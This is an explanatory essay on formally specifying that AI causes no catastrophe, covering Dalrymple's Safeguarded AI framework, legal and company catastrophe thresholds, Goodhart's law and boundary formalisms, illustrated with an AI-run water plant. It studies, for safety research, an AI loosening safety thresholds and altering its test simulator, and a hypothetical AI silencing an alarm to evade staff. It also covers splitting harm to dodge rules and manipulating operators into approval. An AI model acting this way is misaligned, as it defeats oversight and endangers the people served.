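# Specifying that a catastrophe does not occur: linking human concepts to causal mechanisms

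## Why specify the absence of catastrophe, and what a specification is

A safety specification is a precise condition that an AI system's behaviour, or the effects of that behaviour, must satisfy. Engineers routinely write such conditions for robots, drones and medical devices. Writing them for an AI system that acts in the open world is much harder, because the words for what people want to avoid ("harm", "poisoning", "disaster") do not readily translate into quantities that a computer can check.

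David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), who directed the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) until 2026, proposed specifying the absence of a catastrophe instead of human values, which are fragile and hard to write down. His August 2023 post, *A list of core AI safety problems*, also allows for perhaps a handful of bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. He called this approach "de-pessimizing", which means ruling out the worst outcomes without trying to pick the best one. Ruling out catastrophe first would give people time to work, with less risk, on what he considers the harder problem of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the idea of an AI that pursues what humanity would want after full reflection.

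Dalrymple wrote that non-catastrophe would still take a lot of effort to specify, with the difficulty concentrated in "bridging between high-level human concepts and the causal mechanisms" through which an AI can act on the world. He claims both that excluding catastrophe takes less specifying than capturing value and that most of the remaining work lies in linking a word like "poisoned" to pumps, pipes and bodies. Either claim could be wrong without the other. For example, someone could accept that a ban on catastrophe is shorter than a theory of value and still think the main difficulty is getting people to agree on what a catastrophe is.

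The plan around the claim has since changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes a shift towards general tools for mathematical assurance, with secure internet connections for power grids and water systems as a leading test case. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that the international coordination he had counted on was no longer feasible. He still thought the approach was technically possible wherever people can reliably audit the specification of a hazard. He estimated that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify tightly enough to leave only one right answer.

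### A water plant

Suppose an AI runs the drinking-water plant for a city of a million people for 30 days. It makes one decision an hour, 720 in all. It can set the pumps that dose chlorine and other treatment chemicals. It can open and close valves to choose where the water comes from and which districts receive it. It can also send messages to the staff, who may act on them. Sensors report flow, pressure, acidity, cloudiness and chlorine at the plant and at a few points in the pipes. The AI must meet the condition "the residents are not poisoned", which any resident would understand.

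No sensor measures that, and nobody can find out by trying every plan, because even ten possible settings an hour give 10^720 different months. A trajectory is one such month, including all the states of the plant and the city and all the AI's actions, in order. The taps could run clean on day 30 even if a thousand people had died on day 12, so the condition has to cover the whole trajectory.

### World model, specification, verifier

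*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework for checking a condition like this, which has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects the outside world. It should represent both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can defend a single probability, so the model holds a set of possibilities instead. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that produces an auditable guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as the computation runs longer.

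Some conditions need no world model. For example, "Whatever the sensors read, never command a chlorine dose above the legal limit" relates the AI's inputs to its outputs, so a verifier can check it by examining the controller alone. But an AI that meets this condition could still poison many people by opening a valve to a contaminated reservoir. To rule that out, the condition has to cover how the AI's commands affect the water supply and the people who drink from it, and only a world model connects the commands to those effects. A world model also lets the condition refer to latent variables, which nobody observes directly (such as a resident's state of health), and to what would have happened if the AI had acted differently.

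The model can leave things out, and how detailed it should be depends on the condition. A coarser model can make the condition easier to state and check, but it is less accurate. Conditions on a whole system can also be easier to write than conditions on its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, for which people can define safety even though nobody can formally define what it means for the vision system to recognise objects correctly.

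"World model" also commonly means a neural network that learns to predict what follows from an action. Good prediction is not enough to make such a network safe to plan with. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in observation, memory, dynamics or feedback can all lead to unsafe decisions. Dalrymple means a more explicit model, built on scientific assumptions that people can read. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it would answer questions, such as whether one can prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, rather than simulate the future. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models of this kind as a research direction and says they remain challenging to construct.

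### How a specification differs from a reward function

In reinforcement learning, where an AI learns by trial and error, a reward function assigns a number to what happens and training pushes the AI to make the total as large as possible. A specification is something an AI can satisfy completely. Dalrymple and colleagues count bounded reward functions as a special case and exclude unbounded scores, on the grounds that a condition must be fully satisfiable if it is to relieve the pressure to optimise. An AI that earns reward for purity always has a reason to purify further, whatever that costs the city. An AI that must keep lead below a limit can stop when it gets there. (Some pressure survives even so, since an AI can always try to make success more certain, and for that reason Dalrymple also caps the probability it should aim for.)

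Specifications can also express requirements that reward functions typically cannot. They can set the order and timing of events, for example by requiring that if the contamination alarm trips, the valve closes within an hour and stays closed until staff have taken a sample. They can include counterfactual conditions or conditions that compare several trajectories.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked, not by how feasible it is. The right-hand column applies their levels to the water plant.

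| Level | What serves as the specification | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The AI simply runs the plant |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Engineers approve whatever looks fine |
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A language model applies "do not poison anyone" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal conditions for limited, tractable properties | Chlorine at the outlet stays below a limit |
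| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks tying some human concepts to physical states | A formula about illness, with a trained network to detect who is ill |
| 5 | Conditions that AI assembles from parts, all of which people audit | A definition of poisoning built from audited pieces on pipes, toxins and organs |
| 6 | Hand-written formal conditions for comprehensive safety properties | The same coverage, written by people |
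| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | All that the residents value, water included |

Dalrymple wants to postpone the level 7 problem. A condition that excludes catastrophe in general belongs at level 5 or 6, and his plan to have AI do much of the formal work suggests level 5.

### Goodhart's law and the price of a safe objective

The chlorine limit at level 3 is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the concept people mean. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that once people or machines optimise for a measure, it stops being a reliable guide to what they chose it to represent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law from a remark by Charles Goodhart on monetary economics, through a rewording by Keith Hoskin, to Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular. A proxy tracks the real goal in familiar conditions,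 and strong optimisation leads away from those conditions. In the training of chatbots, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the true objective first improves along with the proxy, then gets worse while the proxy keeps rising. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the breakdown happens in situations unlike the training data, where superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score. The law has exceptions, and whether it applies depends partly on how extreme the errors in the proxy can get compared with the goal itself. But it clearly applies to a plant whose AI must keep one sensor reading low, because the AI can lower the reading without cleaning the water.

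Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe almost this case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They imagine an AI that maintains an energy grid's software and is scored on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the AI loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator that tests its code. The authors write that a designer can patch any one of these failures after spotting it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

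They back this with a theorem about an agent that knows its environment and maximises a proxy for its designer's preferences over outcomes. If the result is to stay above a catastrophe threshold, the proxy must carry a minimum number of bits of information about those preferences:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most easily attained outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between probabilities, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and pursuing an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. With that D, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits if p is one in a billion, but may need fewer than three if p is 0.9.

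The theorem supports Dalrymple's pessimism about writing down value, but it also applies to his alternative, because it holds for yes-or-no proxies and a condition that excludes catastrophe is one of those. However, the basic theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of all the others, so knowing that one outcome is safe gives no information about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version for groups of outcomes that share a value, where p becomes the chance of landing anywhere in the most attainable group. If some easily described group, say "the city has an ordinary month", is both safe and nearly always attainable, the bound falls to a few bits. They doubt that grouping helps much, but their argument assumes that an agent able to reach one outcome in a group could reach any other in it just as well, which seems wrong for a group as broad as "an ordinary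 month".

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple had in effect bet on the existence of such a group some years earlier. In December 2022, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, called the bet the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, "deontic" meaning to do with duties and prohibitions. It holds that there is a set of features of finite trajectories in the world model, each taking values in (−∞, 0], with these properties:

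- People can understand the features.
- If all of them are near 0, one can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable, meaning that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses its future.
- Bringing them all to 0 is feasible with high probability, using technology within the reach of science.

At the plant, one feature might be minus the number of residents who take in more than a safe dose of any toxin. Its maximum is 0, so very pure water in one district cannot offset a poisoning in another. Meeting one of the last two requirements makes the other harder to meet. A plant that delivers no water poisons nobody, but its customers then drink from the river, so the set also needs a feature for water supply. Each added feature makes it harder to bring them all to 0 at once. In a footnote, davidad calls the statement a simplification because, during an initial period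 of large-scale building, only the AI's own impact on the features would count.

In the comments, davidad argued against relying on people to judge plans, because human judgement of outcomes is buggy and inconsistent, and judgement of plans is worse. He wanted a formal property that demands less than everything humanity would endorse on reflection but is strong enough to rule out killing everyone. He cited laws as a precedent because they draw bright lines around definitely bad things. He was optimistic mainly because of work to formalise the boundaries of people and institutions, but he offered no finished list of features.

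The best-known illustration is Dalrymple's, as reported in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, April 2023), which he proofread. You can be confident that your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, even if you don't understand music at all. The example shows that a simple limit on a physical quantity can protect something people care about without any theory of why they care about it.

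The headphone example shows less about how to find the limit. WHO's *Safe listening devices and systems*, a standard that the World Health Organization wrote with the International Telecommunication Union, allows adults 80 decibels for 40 hours a week and children 75. The limit is therefore a dose over time, and it depends on who is listening. The standard took two years to draft, even though research had already linked sound levels to hearing loss. The limit also works because headphones don't pursue goals, whereas a capable AI that does might find other ways to cause the harm. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple hopes for safety for a few weeks, until a better solution is found, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

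Some catastrophes may have no instrument that detects them the way a decibel meter detects noise. A commenter on the 2023 list asked how anyone could specify AI-driven persuasion that leaves everyone "effectively insane" without first specifying human values, since the difference between persuading and manipulating seems to depend on them. Dalrymple replied that his system would accept from a superintelligence only arguments that a plan meets the specification, never arguments about what is good, and that a world model largely agnostic about human behaviour would steer the search away from propaganda. The commenter did not see how that would work in detail. Dalrymple described a way to make manipulation less likely but did not define it. The problem applies to some extent even to a water supply, because the plant's AI can send messages to staff. It is plausible that non-catastrophe is easier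 to specify than value for harms that leave physical traces, but much less plausible for harms to what people believe.

Dalrymple's view of the comparison has also shifted. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a January 2026 discussion with Vals, he said that training on human writing already gives language models a pretty good idea of what being good means, although specifying a reward function for a model trained from scratch would be almost impossibly hard. If he is right, conveying values to an AI in plain language may be easier than he thought in 2023. Such a description would still be a level 2 specification, with nothing that a verifier could check.

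### Causal models and interventions

The claim about bridging refers to causal mechanisms by which an AI can intervene, where "causal mechanism" and "intervene" are technical terms. A causal model is a set of variables with equations describing how each depends on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, such a model predicts the effects of interventions as well as a system's ordinary behaviour. An intervention sets a variable from outside. It need not involve human action, according to the encyclopedia's entry *Causation and Manipulability*, so a software command to a pump qualifies.

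An example with invented numbers has three variables: contamination in the river (R), the chlorine dose (D) and the number of residents who fall ill (S). The staff add more chlorine when the river is dirtier, so D = 2R. Contamination makes people ill and chlorine prevents some of the illness, so S = 50R − 20D. On a clean day R is 1, the dose is 2 and 10 people fall ill. On a dirty day R is 3, the dose is 6 and 30 people fall ill. In the plant's records, more chlorine goes with more illness, and a system that had learned only this pattern would predict 10 cases whenever the dose is 2. But if an AI sets the dose to 2 on a dirty day, it replaces the staff's rule and leaves the equation for illness unchanged, so 150 − 40 = 110 people fall ill.

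Each of the AI's 720 decisions is an intervention of this sort, so a usable specification has to connect "poisoned" to variables that respond to interventions in known ways. In the toy model, one equation makes this whole connection. In a real city, it would depend on the chemistry of the treatment, the flow through the pipes, how much each person drinks and what a given toxin does to a liver.

How much of the difficulty lies there is debatable. Another commenter on the 2023 list doubted that a verifier could handle a realistic world model, which has an enormous number of states, unless someone first simplified it. The guarantee would then depend on the quality of the simplification. Dalrymple agreed that simplification was critical and that there was a trade-off between computing time and the tightness of the bounds, but maintained that the bounds could be sound. He called a good framework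 for composing world models out of parts "the hard part", or at least the part to work on first. On that view, "bridging" includes much of the science of a city's water supply, and the top-level condition might be only a few lines long.

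## Which outcomes count as a catastrophe

Even a condition of a few lines involves several decisions about what to count. The catastrophe predicate is a function C that takes a trajectory τ and returns 1 if a catastrophe occurs in it and 0 otherwise. A first attempt for the water plant might be:

C(τ) = 1 if N(τ) > 50, otherwise 0

Here N(τ) is the number of residents whom the water kills or seriously injures. Nobody can compute N until the drafters have settled these points:

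- Whom to count. "Residents" leaves out commuters, who drink the same water, and perhaps unborn children, whom lead harms more than it harms adults.
- What to count as harm. Death is clear enough, but people could argue about a week of vomiting, or a slight loss of intelligence in thousands of children.
- How long to keep counting. The AI acts for 30 days, but arsenic can cause cancer decades later. Either the model has to run on long after the AI's last decision, or the predicate has to count exposures instead of illnesses.
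- Whether to add up separate events. Two victims a day for 30 days makes 60, though no single day looks like a disaster.
- Which deaths to put down to the AI. If 0.9% of a city's million people die each year, about 740 die in any 30 days, so a predicate that counted every death would return 1 for every possible month. Separating out the AI's share takes a formal definition of causing harm.

### Definitions in law and company policy

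Legislators and AI companies have already made some of these choices, and their choices differ. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires the larger developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Its effective date is January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

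Under the act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

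- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The act leaves out risks from lawful federal activity and from information that is already public in a similar form. It also does not count a fall in share prices as a loss of property.

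MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that set the threshold at 100 people but covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final version lowers the threshold to 50 and no longer adds up harms across a course of conduct. The act also requires the state's Department of Technology to review certain definitions every year, such as which models count as frontier models, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

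OpenAI works with two definitions. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising this framework. OpenAI still applied it on September 1, when it announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. For legal compliance the company has a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The risks it covers include more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. That figure drops the serious injuries that the act counts. (An early analysis for the California State Assembly also shortened the threshold to deaths.)

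Anthropic avoids numbers in its own policy. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems as examples, and leaves legal thresholds to other documents. Version 3.4 has been in effect since July 8 (Anthropic, 2026). The federal bill that Anthropic drafted that autumn did use numbers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block only models that threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

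### One poisoning, five answers

Suppose that on day 12 the plant's AI silences an alarm that would have brought in the staff, then opens the valve to a contaminated reservoir. The water gravely injures 3,000 people, 40 of whom die, and causes $300 million in property damage. In a second version, the AI harms the same 3,000 people in sixty separate contaminations of 50 people each, two a day. The table applies only the severity thresholds and, for the act and its draft, the conditions attached to those thresholds.

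| Definition | One contamination, 3,000 victims | Sixty contaminations, 50 victims each |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if silencing the alarm counts as evading control | No, since no incident has more than 50 victims |
| The earlier draft in MultiState | Yes, if it involved a "dangerous capability" | Yes on the same condition, if the sixty form one course of conduct |
| OpenAI's legal framework | Not by its figures | Not by its figures |
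| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.1 | No, since the damage stays within one city | No, for the same reason |

The case meets the Preparedness Framework's threshold, by far the higher of OpenAI's two, because grave injuries count toward it. Surprisingly, the same case falls short of the legal framework's threshold of 50 fatalities. The legal framework's list of risks is open-ended, though, so OpenAI could still choose to treat the case as covered. These texts exist to trigger reports and safeguards rather than to serve a verifier, but writing them still meant answering the questions that anyone drafting C has to answer.

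The second column depends on the word "incident", which the act does not define separately. If one faulty dosing rule caused all sixty contaminations, a court might well treat them as one incident. A verifier would need a rule for grouping harms, perhaps by cause, by district or by day. An AI under pressure to satisfy the condition can get around any such rule by spreading the harm over more incidents. Adding up the harm over the whole trajectory prevents this, but then ordinary mishaps accumulate over a long period and eventually cross the threshold.

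### Countable terms and vague ones

Deaths, dollars and training operations are countable. "Serious injury" is nearly countable, since doctors could agree on a list of conditions. "Materially contribute" and "evading control" are harder to define precisely, and "meaningful human oversight" brings back most of the vagueness that the numbers removed.

At the plant, an operator might see each of the 720 decisions on a screen and click "approve" after four seconds. Few people would call that meaningful oversight. The drafters could instead require that a qualified person have ten minutes and all the sensor readings before each decision takes effect. This can be checked, but it is a proxy for meaningful oversight, and an AI could satisfy it while presenting the readings in a way that always leads to approval. Meaningful oversight depends on what the operator understood, and the world model may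 have no variable for that.

A drafter who only wants to exclude catastrophe can avoid this problem by leaving out the phrase about meaningful oversight. In SB 53, the phrase narrows the second kind of conduct, because a killing under meaningful oversight does not qualify. A predicate that counted the killing regardless of oversight would be easier to check and would exclude more. The threshold of 50 victims can be handled in the same way. Nothing important separates 50 victims from 51, but a drafter who worries about the line can lower it to 10 and still exclude every trajectory that the old line excluded. Drafters can count any doubtful outcome as a catastrophe, but this rules out more plans, and doing it too often leaves no workable way of running the plant.

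Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should aim to reduce every harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, and that setting catastrophic harms apart draws arbitrary distinctions. They are discussing how to define a field of research, but their objection also applies to a specification that rules out only catastrophes. For example, an AI that sent foul-tasting, barely legal water to the poorest districts every day would satisfy a condition against mass poisoning. Limiting the list to catastrophes is still practical for Dalrymple's purpose, because a shorter list is easier to write and verify, but other rules would have to deal with the foul water.

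### From bodies to beliefs

Some catastrophes are much easier to describe in physical terms than others, and mass death is the easiest. Doctors have working criteria for death and registrars count deaths, so most of the work is tracing each death to its cause.

Engineers can specify loss of infrastructure as a quantity over time, such as less than 50 litres of safe water per person per day for more than three days in a row. Financial loss is a worse measure because it depends on prices and on what owners choose to claim.

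Permanent loss of human control is only partly physical. Staff can test on any given day whether the manual switch closes the valve. But control depends on what would happen if people tried to override the AI, even if nobody tries, and permanence depends on all later times, which a 30-day trajectory does not include. One workable version is to check whether, from the state on day 30, some sequence of staff actions would return the plant to manual operation within a week. A world model could be used to check this for pumps and valves, but nobody has a list of the actions to check for a whole society. OpenAI's legal framework defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and describes its tiers for this risk as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

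Corrupted judgement is the hardest outcome to specify. A sound argument and a manipulative one can produce the same change of mind, and nobody knows how to use a description of the brain to tell which kind was responsible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion. A model would reach it by producing content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Applying that test requires deciding what people's natural interest is.

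OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The company said persuasion did not fit its criteria, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and wrote that the need for a response from society did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. OpenAI's legal framework has since included manipulation again, but the company expects monitoring after release to work better for this risk than evaluation before release, whereas Dalrymple's verifier has to finish its check before the AI acts.

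### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, raised AI persuasion as an objection to Dalrymple's 2023 list. Dai called the problem "values-complete or metaphilosophy-complete". The term "complete" comes from complexity theory, where a solution to a complete problem would also solve every other problem in its class. Metaphilosophy here means an account of what counts as good philosophical reasoning, which Dai allowed might replace a full specification of values. If Dai is right, specifying a ban on this one catastrophe would be about as much work as specifying the theory of value that Dalrymple wants to postpone.

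Suppose the plant's AI tells the staff that the contamination alarm is too sensitive and persuades them to raise its threshold. This may be good advice. A world model could help establish whether the alarm is too sensitive, but it would be less useful for judging whether the staff changed their minds for good reasons. If the dispute is about how much risk the city should accept in return for cheaper water, facts about the alarm won't settle it.

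Dalrymple replies that the system would accept only descriptive arguments about whether a plan meets the specification. People would settle all questions about values earlier, while drafting the specification, with help from AI assistants no smarter than they are.

The restriction protects the people who approve the plan. To protect everyone affected by it, Dalrymple relies on two features of the design. The AI loses points when the world diverges from how it would have gone if no powerful AI had acted, and the world model includes a lot of Knightian uncertainty about human decisions. A plan that works only if the staff believe a certain message therefore fails verification, because the guarantee has to hold however they respond.

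A message that manipulates the staff as a side effect is harder to exclude. If the model allows every possible human response whether or not the AI sends the message, the worst case is the same either way, and the AI has no reason to stay silent. The model needs at least a crude rule that messages widen the range of what people might do. This rule contains no values, but it penalises a useful warning as much as propaganda. Dai asked a related question about how Dalrymple would define divergence so that the AI avoids interfering but still achieves its goals, given that everything it does has butterfly effects. Dalrymple gave no definition in that exchange.

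The drafting stage also has a weakness, because an assistant with only human-level intelligence can still be very persuasive, and it would be talking to the people who write the norms. Dalrymple also conceded that someone could misuse the system by adding a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The resulting controller would probably produce persuasive arguments when used.

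The water plant's designers can easily get around the objection by restricting the AI to a fixed list of messages, such as "chlorine at outlet 3 is 0.3 mg per litre". This excludes nearly all persuasion without defining it. An AI that advises a government could not do its job under such a rule, because the government wants arguments from it. Dai's objection therefore seems right for AI systems whose work is reasoning with people, but much weaker for those that mainly operate machines.

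### A catastrophe with no event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that happens gradually, on no particular date. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and so does the pressure to serve human interests. Changes in one area speed up changes in another, for instance when companies that employ few people use their wealth to influence law. People could permanently lose their influence over these systems even if no AI seized power and each step looked reasonable.

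SB 53 would not cover this, because there is no incident. OpenAI's severity threshold counts deaths and economic damage, but economic output might well rise throughout. Anthropic's "fundamental destabilization of global systems" might fit, depending on who interprets it. Anthropic also has a threshold for sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Such wording can cover delayed harm, but applying it still requires someone to estimate the odds.

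A condition that only limits change over each 30-day period can miss a slow decline. Suppose the share of the plant's operations that the staff could run without the AI shrinks by 2% each month. A rule that allows a loss of at most 5% a month would never be broken, yet after five years the share would be down to about 30% of where it began. The condition can prevent this by limiting the level as well as the change, for example by requiring that the staff can always run the plant by hand for 72 hours and testing this with a drill every quarter. This makes the staff's control of a single plant measurable, but nobody has a comparable test for whether citizens still control a state, where a drill would be hard to arrange.

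### Whether anyone can fully specify harm

Robin Young, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argues that these gaps are unavoidable. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, states a theorem about any specification of a concept that is "external" to it:

I(O; I) < H(O)

O is the truth about whether a state of the world is harmful. H(O) is its entropy, the average number of bits needed to learn the answer. I is the specification, and I(O; I) is the mutual information, the average number of those bits that the specification supplies. The proof sketch starts from the claim that O contains information the specification lacks, because O is external. A perfect specification would determine O completely, which contradicts that claim.

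The theorem depends almost entirely on the word "external". Standard information theory gives only I(O; I) ≤ H(O), with equality when the specification settles every case. If a regulator defines harm as more than 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the engineers copy that rule into the specification, the specification captures an external definition perfectly. To get the strict inequality, I(O; I) < H(O), Young has to assume that the specification lacks some information about harm, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove. A later summary, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), derives the result from externality and the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. That inequality alone also gives only "at most", not "less than".

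The assumption is still plausible for a word like "harm". Young measures a concept's ambiguity by its semantic entropy, −Σ P(m) log P(m), where P(m) is the probability that people have meaning m in mind. If a third of people take "harm" to mean physical injury, a third emotional distress and a third economic damage, the entropy is about 1.6 bits, and no single definition will match everyone's use.

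Even so, a condition that only has to be sufficient for safety does not need to separate harmful plans from harmless ones perfectly. Take 1,000 equally likely plans for the plant, 100 of them harmful, so that H(O) is about 0.47 bits. A cautious specification that accepts 300 harmless plans and rejects the other 700, 600 of which are also harmless, supplies only 12% of the information in O. Another specification that classifies every plan correctly except for one harmful plan, which it accepts, supplies 98%. Young proposes this percentage as a measure of alignment, where a lower figure means a more dangerous system. The second specification scores much better on this measure, but only the first rules out harm. A capable optimiser could well choose the one harmful plan that the second specification accepts.

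Young's argument is stronger when every available plan is harmful in some sense. In one of the paper's examples, a medical AI must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. A condition that excluded harm in every sense would rule out both choices. The plant would face the same problem if its only clean reservoir held enough water for half the city. A high threshold such as mass death leaves more plans available than "harm" does, since there are usually some that nobody would call a catastrophe. Caution about definitions also does not protect against a chemical that nobody yet knows is toxic.

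Instead of specifying harm, Young proposes hardware limits on an AI's speed, force and reach, which would work like a circuit breaker whatever the software did. Such limits are sufficient conditions, like the 80-decibel limit for headphones. At the plant, a dosing pump too small to deliver a toxic amount of chlorine would protect the residents from an overdose without anyone having to define harm, but it would not protect them from water let in through the valve to the contaminated reservoir.

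## Protecting the boundaries of people and institutions instead of listing outcomes

A list of catastrophes covers only the outcomes its drafters thought of. Dalrymple hoped to replace most of the list with one general requirement that the AI not cross the boundaries separating people, and perhaps other living systems, from their surroundings. A bullet and a virus both get inside a body without going through anything the person controls, so one rule might cover both without naming either.

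### Property Q

In the 2022 plan that introduced the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, davidad called this general property Q and placed it between two others:

All Principles That Human CEV Would Endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't Kill Everyone

The arrows mean "implies". Any trajectory that satisfies every principle humanity would endorse on reflection also satisfies Q, and any trajectory that satisfies Q leaves at least some people alive.

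Either implication could fail. If Q does not imply survival, Q is too weak, and a verifier could approve a plan that kills everyone. If ideal values do not imply Q, Q is too strict, because it forbids something those values would allow, such as an operation the patient asked for. A rule that is too strict is less dangerous, but people have a good reason not to adopt it.

Dalrymple expected Q to combine many properties. Together they would limit some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. The work on boundaries that had made him optimistic came from Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers. (In March 2024 Dalrymple marked the plan as largely outdated by the thesis for his ARIA programme.)

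### Markov blankets

Critch's examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a yard, a firewall and a national border (collected in Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, 2023). Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. If he is right, an AI could respect a person's boundary without first working out what that person wants.

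The mathematical counterpart is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside of a system independent once you know their values. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) writes η for the outside, μ for the inside and b for the boundary, and gives the condition as:

P(η, μ | b) = P(η | b) × P(μ | b)

The bar means "given". If you already know the state of the boundary, learning about the outside does not improve your predictions about the inside.

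Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the world into four parts. The environment is E and the inside of the living system, its "viscera", is V. The active boundary A consists of the features that the inside mostly controls, which one can read as actions. The passive boundary P consists of the features that the environment mostly controls, which one can read as perceptions. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) uses a similar split, in which the outside never directly influences the active part and the inside never directly influences the sensory part. Critch asks for this separation only approximately, and measures departures from it with a quantity he calls infiltration:

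Infil = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

V′ and A′ are the inside and the actions one time step later. I is mutual information, here the number of bits the environment adds to a prediction of V′ and A′ once V, A and P are known. Agg combines the values from all the time steps, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest. Information leaking the other way, as in mind-reading, is exfiltration. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket.

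### A person and a glass of water

For a woman sitting in her kitchen, V is her brain and organs, A is her movements and speech, P is whatever her eyes, ears and tongue register, and E is everything else. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the smoke alarm is ringing, and that if it is, she hears it and leaves. Once you know what her ears registered, also knowing whether the alarm is ringing doesn't help you predict what she will do, so infiltration is 0 bits.

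Now suppose there is a 50% chance that her glass of water contains a tasteless toxin, and that she collapses if it does. Her thoughts, movements and sensations don't help predict whether she will collapse, but the contents of the glass determine it, so infiltration is 1 bit.

The number of bits does not measure harm. If the chance of toxin were 1%, infiltration would be about 0.08 bits, but the toxin would be just as deadly. If the toxin were certain to be present, infiltration would be 0, because the glass would provide no new information. An AI that always poisoned the water would therefore get a perfect score. To avoid this, a verifier has to compare two interventions, one that makes the water toxic and one that makes it clean.

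The result also depends on what P includes and how long each time step lasts. Suppose P includes the lining of her gut and each step lasts a millisecond. The toxin then passes from the water to the gut lining and then to the blood, so the outside never acts directly on the inside, and infiltration is again 0. It would also be 0 for a bullet, which has to go through the skin. If each step lasts an hour, a friendly conversation counts as infiltration, because a visitor who is still outside at the start of the hour has changed her thoughts by the end of it. Critch left the resolution of time steps to future work and did not think it crucial, but it changes the result in this example.

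Dalrymple's version avoids some of these problems. He set it out in reply to a commenter's questions on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*. On his account, a boundary does not divide up physical space. It divides up a causal model that is itself an abstraction of the more detailed physical one. An AI pierces the boundary if its action widens this gap:

error of the model with the boundary − error of the best model that also allows influences across it

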